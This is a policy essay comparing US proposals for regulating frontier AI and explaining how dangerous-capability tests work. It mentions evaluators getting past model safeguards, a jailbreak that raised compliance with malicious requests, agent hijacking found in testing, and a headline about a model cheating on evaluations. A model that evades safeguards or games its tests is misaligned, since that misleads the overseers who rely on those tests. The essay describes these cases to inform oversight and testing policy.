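Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The June draft included protections for employees of AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public, including an employee, could report an incident confidentially, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing that employee. This gap is serious because outside auditors depend heavily on insiders to tell them where to look, but it is also one of the easiest to fix.

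The bill is vague about what happens when a company rejects the verifier's advice. The company has 14 days after a regular report to say what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company can be fined for failing to answer, or for lying in its later report to the government, but the bill sets no specific penalty for answering honestly that it will do very little. Regulations might fill this gap. The government can step in if the danger becomes imminent, but a serious problem that is less urgent could remain for months.

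Trahan's revisions of 19 November address some of these weaknesses. They would have the government assign evaluators to companies, strengthen the evaluators' access, let officials order corrections, and require companies to report near misses. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

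Aviation shows why near misses are worth collecting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Most of these mistakes hurt nobody, so investigators would otherwise never hear about them. AI companies would have a similar reason to stay quiet about a model that almost escaped their controls, and a confidential system would probably get more honest reports than one that led to a fine.

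### Two other ways to divide the work

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. It relies on government evaluators rather than private ones and would let a public authority refuse a model before release, so it belongs partly with the proposals to require approval. Its evaluators would not depend on AI companies for their income, but the government would have to find and pay them.

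Anthropic has proposed lighter rules. Politico revealed on 16 October that the company had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the companies and their models. In the June policy paper behind the draft, Anthropic wanted the rules to cover only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

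| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | What triggers a stop | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses and the developer chooses; the government would assign evaluators under Trahan's revision | The developer, in the July bill | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI outline | Government evaluators | Probably taxpayers | Evaluation before release | A public authority |
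| AEGIS draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | The developer | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |

The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would both limit the government's power to restrict models. Under the FRONTIER Act, no official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. The AEGIS draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would have to go through the judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since the government forced it to take two models offline in June. But other companies and their customers would also benefit from knowing who can shut a service down and how to appeal. An agency could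 still try to get around the FRONTIER Act's rule by claiming another reason for restricting a model, such as keeping it away from foreign spies.

### One finding under two bills

An example shows how the FRONTIER Act and AEGIS differ. Suppose that by 2031 Larkfield has grown to $8 billion in annual revenue and counts as a very large developer. Its newest model is already on sale. On 1 March an outside evaluator gets around the safeguards and discovers that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. The instructions go well beyond what the student could find elsewhere.

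Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator first has to decide how urgent the problem is. If the model fails the bill's safety standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the case could go as follows:

- **By 4 March**, the evaluator must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. It has 72 hours from the moment it reaches its conclusion.
- **On 6 March**, the Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the model. Normally, Larkfield must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order can be narrow, for example covering only certain customers.
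- **By 16 March**, Larkfield can ask for a quick hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 15 April to hold the hearing and decide. The government has to show that there is adequate evidence for the order.
- **By 20 April**, the provisional order runs out. If the Secretary wants to keep the model offline, the department must make a full written finding and issue a final order first.
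- **After the final order**, the suspension can last another 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Larkfield can now challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Disobeying an order could cost Larkfield $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained in substantial part on the model's output.

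If the evaluator thinks the problem is serious but not imminent, the model stays on sale. Suppose an earlier report had called Larkfield's safeguards adequate. The evaluator now has seven days, until 8 March, to tell the company and the government that this is no longer true. Larkfield has until 15 March to say what it will do, and the evaluator has another week to judge the reply. The company has until 29 March to send its response and the evaluator's opinion to the government. These steps could all be complete four weeks after the discovery without anyone being required to fix the model.

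Under AEGIS, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. If it discovered the risk on 1 March but finished the assessment on 31 March, the deadline would be 3 April. A responsible evaluator would probably report it much sooner, but the law should not depend on that. Commerce could then ask a judge to suspend the model, but Larkfield could keep selling it until the judge agreed.

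As CNA and Baker Botts describe the draft, the judge would act only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That would include Larkfield's virus but not the nerve agent in the earlier example, which is a chemical weapon. The FRONTIER Act covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. There seems to be no good reason to treat a nerve agent that could kill thousands of people differently from a virus that could kill as many.

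### A minister or a judge

Neither bill clearly settles whether Larkfield's model is an "imminent" danger. The evaluator has found that the model can help make a virus, but not that anyone is trying to make one. If "imminent" means that an attack must be on the way, officials would almost never be able to act in time, because evaluators don't usually learn of terrorists' plans. The FRONTIER Act defines the term more broadly than that. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. A model on sale that could help any of its users start an epidemic arguably creates that risk already. The government would probably make this argument, and a developer would reply that it leaves the word "imminent" with no meaning.

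The choice between the Secretary and a judge depends on which mistake seems worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could take Larkfield's model offline in a day. Until a final order was in place, ordinary courts could not review the provisional one and could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. In the meantime, the Commerce Department would hold a hearing before an officer whom the Secretary may choose. If the order was a mistake, Larkfield could lose 45 days of sales, or almost $1 billion if all of its $8 billion in revenue came from this model.

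A Secretary could also abuse the power by issuing a provisional order to punish a company that had annoyed the President, and the company would have to wait weeks for an independent judge. The FRONTIER Act provides some protection by requiring the Secretary to explain the order, tell Congress within three days, and say what would lead to its withdrawal. A second provisional order about the same activity would need materially different facts. Even so, the decision would rest with a member of the President's cabinet, who could overrule the Under Secretary's technical advice.

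The AEGIS procedure protects companies better but could leave a dangerous model on sale for longer. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, so speed is a smaller problem than expertise. A judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. If the evidence was uncertain and the government had to prove its case, the model would stay on sale. No official could withhold permission while the evidence was unclear, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

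A sensible compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within about a week. That would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and cut the longest period without outside review from 45 days to about seven, though it would not make the technical question easier.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let officials "block or deter dangerous deployments" and require developers to test their models, be open about the results and accept independent evaluation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the draft lets the government block deployments, but only in a narrow set of emergencies and if a judge agrees.

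Bullock had been more enthusiastic about the FRONTIER Act itself, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that a bipartisan bill "this good and serious" would have seemed impossible not long before. In the same column, Anita Chabria worried that preventing a catastrophe would largely depend on the federal government being competent enough to do it.

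On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation that is considerably stricter than the draft the company was showing to Congress in the autumn. It includes independent safety testing and government authority to block models found unsafe. It would also require risk assessments before training or internal use, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

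### Can the company choose its own auditor?

All of this depends on evaluators reporting bad news about companies that may be paying them. The FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. AEGIS has a similar rule on payment. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

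The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. Gujarat required some industrial plants to have their pollution measured by outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest kept choosing their own auditors.

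In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants to see whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate drop, and the dirtiest plants accounted for much of it.

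The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It also dealt with pollution, which a second technician could measure again. Two evaluators who repeat the same AI test should get similar results, but they may disagree about whether those results mean the model is too dangerous, and no instrument can settle that. Reputation might also matter more to a well-known AI evaluator than to one of many small pollution auditors. Still, the gap between 7% and 59% is large enough that anyone who wants companies to pick their own evaluators should have to explain why AI would be different.

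The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes part of the Gujarat solution. The government can order an extra assessment to reproduce or check an evaluator's findings, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements. It must also revoke an evaluator's licence in certain cases, such as when the evaluator failed to report that models it verified had inadequate safeguards. But very large developers would still choose their own verifiers. Trahan's revision to have verifiers assigned would remove that choice, and the Gujarat results suggest that it may be her most valuable revision. Congress could go further by collecting a fee from every covered developer and paying evaluators from a common fund.

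Fathom's Freedman wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The FRONTIER Act would hold them accountable mainly through their licences, because it would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, few organisations would take the job, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any verifier. But losing a licence is a small penalty compared with the harm that a careless verifier might miss.

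The relationship is even closer in aviation, where the FAA lets selected employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX described how badly this could go wrong. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the new flight-control system activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that the company had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

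The comparison with Boeing is imperfect because the evaluators in the AI bills would be outsiders, who would have less to fear from a manager but would also know less about the product. The 737 MAX case is more relevant as a warning about the regulator, because the FAA had delegated so much work that it no longer understood an important part of the plane well enough to ask the right questions. A Commerce Department that licensed evaluators and filed their reports could end up in the same position.

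### How much testing could the government do?

The government could instead do the testing itself, as the SAFE AI outline proposes. Governments often avoid this because it requires more staff and money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates.

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement, is tiny by comparison. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. If each employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, that money pays for about 33 people and no computing. Suppose six companies each release six important models or updates a year, and ten people need a month to test each one. Testing would take 30 full-time employees, leaving three to design new tests, investigate incidents and run the office.

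The June draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years. At $100 million a year, it could afford around ten times as many people, or a smaller staff with a lot of computing. That is little money for the federal government, and it would pay for serious testing of the most important models. Hiring would be harder, because federal rules limit most salaries to around $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some researchers will accept lower pay for public service, but an agency that needs hundreds of them can't count on that.

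Even with private evaluators, the government would need a capable office to decide which evaluators deserve a licence, notice when their methods are out of date, and advise the Secretary when one reports an emergency. The FRONTIER Act gives most of these jobs to the new Under Secretary. It lets the department charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The bill itself provides no money for licensing evaluators or checking their work.

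There may also be too few private evaluators at first. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for an AI company, and many evaluators depend on the companies for access or income. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show they are independent of the industry, which is a good rule but will exclude some of the most qualified applicants. Congress's auditors would have to report every year on whether there were enough evaluators and how independent they were.

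A shortage of verifiers could delay the whole system. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the law passed to write the licensing rules. Existing very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government first licensed one with room for a new client. If the bill became law in January 2027 and that licence was issued as soon as the rules were due, these developers could wait until July 2028. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

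## The case for voluntary testing without new mandates

Outside verification under the FRONTIER Act might not begin until mid-2028. The Trump administration set up its own testing programme in about two months in the summer of 2026 by making participation voluntary. Supporters of this approach would leave companies free to build and release models, let the government test them by agreement, and use the law against anyone who does harm with them.

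### Punish the harm, not the model

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether or not the hacker used AI. Trump's June order tells prosecutors to make such cases a priority. The White House explains in the opening section why the order puts no duties on developers, arguing that America leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In a plan for legislation published in March, the administration asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda*. Under the same plan, states could not penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

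Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A persuasive email may have the same text whether it is meant for customers or for scam victims, so a developer who tries to block scams when the model writes the email will either block a lot of honest marketing or miss most of the fraud. Spam filters, web browsers and banks are better placed to stop the scam because they have information about where the message goes and what the sender asks for.

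Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give lawmakers time to deal with each use as it appears. They would rather make society less vulnerable than rely on policies that keep a dangerous ability in a few hands, because those policies fail as soon as somebody else builds the same thing.

The June order does some of this. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find software flaws and get them fixed. It also directs other agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. A patched hospital computer is safer against every attacker, including one who uses a foreign model that no American regulator has tested.

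But attackers don't have to wait decades to benefit from a new model. They can use it the day it is released, whereas a factory must first retrain its workers. Punishment also does little to deter a terrorist who is prepared to die. And in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the hackers were OpenAI's own agents, so there was no criminal user to prosecute. A court could still hold the developer responsible for an accident like that, but that would still regulate development, only after the harm was done. The case for regulating uses is strong for scams and ordinary hacking but much weaker for a pandemic, because convicting the person who started it would not undo it.

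### Who knows enough to say no

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that new products should be legal by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it would cause serious harm. This is the opposite of the rule that let Frances Kelsey hold back thalidomide. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) quotes Thierer describing Trump's policy as a "try-first" approach.

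David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, wrote in late May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

A voluntary programme also lets officials correct mistakes more easily. Under the June order, the head of the National Security Agency can change the classified test for covered models whenever a better one becomes available, whereas only Congress could lower the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

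Supporters also expect the government to see models earlier if testing is voluntary. The order provides for up to 30 days of government access, while Senator Warner's compulsory version would require only 21. Companies that fear punishment may share only what the law requires and have lawyers answer questions. Even the Atlantic Council, which wants Congress to write binding criteria, warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement.

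Voluntary testing has produced at least one useful result. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found a way to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A regulator with legal powers would have had trouble getting a faster fix. But OpenAI had invited the testers in and had good reason to fix the problem. It is less clear what CAISI could do about a developer that refused testing.

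Opponents of mandates disagree about how much government involvement they would accept. Sacks wants to clear away rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported a ten-year pause on state AI laws in 2025, arguing that 50 sets of rules would endanger national security. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing but support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they think the government needs evidence about what goes wrong. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, would accept some rules for the largest developers. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ball are therefore closer to the supporters of disclosure than to Sacks.

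### From Biden's reports to Trump's 30 days

President Biden's October 2023 order required companies training frontier models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order did not let officials block a release, even if the test results were alarming. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

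Sixteen months later, Trump planned to sign his own order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's access to a model from 90 days to about a month (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*). Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", but both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The lobbying therefore shortened the access period, but even the stricter draft would have let companies refuse access.

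In outline, the order lets a developer with a promising new model ask the government whether it is powerful enough to count as a covered frontier model. The National Security Agency decides, using the classified test. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who can use the model to strengthen their defences before the public has it.

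The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and it doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. A developer can't sue to enforce any of these terms, because the order creates no rights against the government.

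The test covers only hacking, so this process would not apply to Larkfield's model if it could give a student expert help with a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into computers.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of it as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". The framework does not restrict open models that are already out, and a source told Axios that it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump, praising his efforts on AI but urging him to release the text. Some secrecy makes sense because a published hacking test would help developers train models to do well or badly on it, but that is a poor reason to hide the rules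 on who gets early access.

CAISI's agreements with developers continue alongside the framework and cover more than hacking. But in July the Atlantic Council described CAISI as underfunded, with no confirmed director and no authority to restrict a model.

The White House Accord of 29 September covers how companies govern themselves, through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee similar to those that listed companies use to oversee their accounts. Congress made most of these arrangements compulsory for listed companies in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron already had an outside auditor and an audit committee when it collapsed, so having them does not guarantee that they work. Financial auditors can at least compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, but an AI safety auditor has no equally settled standard and may end up checking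 only whether the company has followed its own procedures.

### How the government took Fable offline

The administration's behaviour in June is the strongest evidence against calling its policy hands-off. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments and several private groups had helped attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

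Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. His letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

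The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised it with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix the flaws. It had turned up a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find, and people who defend computer systems make the same request every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But an anonymous White House official complained to Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

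Both accounts could be true. Officials may have had evidence that they did not share, and Anthropic had a product to defend. But if Anthropic's description is right, officials under pressure misjudged a technical finding and treated an ability as dangerous when only the user's purpose could make it so. Each error would support one of the arguments against mandates.

### The law behind the letter

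Export controls normally work through public lists of goods, users and countries. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of deal by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Officials have used such letters fairly often to limit sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but nobody had used one to block exports to every country.

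Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a much weaker basis for a ban on Canadians than for one on Chinese or Russian spies.

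The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors don't think the department already has that power.

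The government's best reply is that foreign users could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Access might then amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

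Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for new controls, and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

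The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide in the Legion case. If so, the government's theory that access counts as an export remains untested, and the Commerce Department could use it again.

### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step amounted to a licence.

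His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, the company released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Most people would call this a licence, because OpenAI asked for permission and waited about 12 days to receive it.

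Conner worries about favouritism. He points out that with no public rules, a government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October, when the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, in *The Many Open Questions*, a piece for the legal publication Lawfare.

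The administration can reply that the order explicitly states that it does not create a licence, and that no developer has to join the framework. The framework did not exist in June, so officials with a real worry about two hacking tools had no agreed way to deal with it and improvised. On this view, the framework should prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic, because a company and the government can now resolve such problems before a launch.

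This is a fair defence of the framework as written. Conner's claim about standards also goes further than the public evidence, since the classified test decides which models are covered, not which are safe enough to sell. But Anthropic had worked with the government before releasing Fable and lost access to its customers anyway. And declining looks risky when Emil Michael of the White House task force suggests that a company that doesn't "cooperate" will face export controls.

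One example of a developer that turned the framework down, released a covered model and suffered no consequences would settle the argument. But neither side has to disclose whether a review took place, so outsiders might not know if this had happened. Until they can find out, it is probably fairest to describe the framework as formally voluntary but risky to refuse.

Some of the strongest complaints come from people who dislike regulation. A senior AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", The Next Web reported. Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". People who oppose mandates because officials might abuse them have at least as much reason to oppose informal pressure, which is harder for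 a company to appeal. A statute that gave officials narrow powers might leave developers freer than they are now.

### Promises that companies can take back

Even with government pressure, this approach depends largely on companies keeping their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to Biden in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed little about it would also have scored badly, so these figures may understate what companies did, but they show how little outsiders could confirm.

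Companies can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic's safety policy used to include one of the industry's best-known pledges, to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, which no law required it to keep. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

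Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably reply that if the most careful company stops while the others carry on, less cautious developers take the lead and the world may be no safer. A company can revise its pledge in response, but a rigid law might not allow for this. Laws can also be short-lived. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and New York deleted its ban on dangerous releases before the ban took effect. Companies also have customers and investors who would notice a serious accident.

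Still, a law binds every company until a legislature publicly repeals it, while a single company can drop a pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient. That is likely to be when competition is fiercest and the pledge matters most. Anthropic's reason for the change was that stopping alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. A rule that applied to all its American competitors would remove much of that problem, though not the part that comes from Chinese competition.

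## Can tests show that a model is safe to release?

Government approval, outside verification and voluntary testing all depend on someone being able to measure how dangerous a model is, and so did Anthropic's old pledge to pause. Tests measure some dangers fairly well, but they are much better at finding a danger than at showing that there is none. Newer models are also harder to test than older ones in some ways.

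### From a task to a decision

A dangerous-capability test starts with a specific threat, such as a chemistry student using a model to make a nerve agent. Testers can't let anyone make a nerve agent, so they choose substitute tasks, such as asking the model to find the mistakes in a laboratory procedure and having chemists grade the answers. They run each task several times, often with the model's safeguards switched off to see what it can do, and turn the results into a score. Somebody compares the score with a danger threshold and decides what to do about the release.

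The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These scores help compare models, but a model that can do each task separately may still be unable to break into a company. AISI therefore also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on one of these networks in two of ten attempts.

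METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests a model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts, known as its 50% time horizon. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

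It takes an argument to get from a test score to a release decision. METR argued, roughly, that a model with a time horizon of a few hours is unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for hacking by what a model can do rather than by a score. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

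In August, after internal tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its new model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached this level, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI limited the release.

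### Why a danger is easier to find than to rule out

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for an attacker. In early December AISI announced that two models had broken in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

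A single success would have been enough to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could do this under the test conditions, but those conditions favored the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had no safeguards, that no security team opposed them, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't prove that Astra could break into any well-defended company.

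The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but its failures are harder to interpret because it may lack the ability or may have needed better tools, a bigger budget or help from a skilled person. In other work, AISI found that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. AISI described its results as a minimum even for the two Astra models.

Human testers can also miss a danger by stopping too soon. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it found that they worked in combination with another kind of attack.

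CAISI's published evaluations avoid part of this problem by comparing models. If all the models face the same tasks with the same tools, a weakness in the test is less likely to change their ranking. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is safe enough, which regulators would need to know under an approval system.

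### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose the imaginary company Larkfield runs its model 1,000 times on a sample of ordinary requests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true chance of a failure is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So, at 95% confidence, Larkfield can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, but it can't rule out anything lower. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

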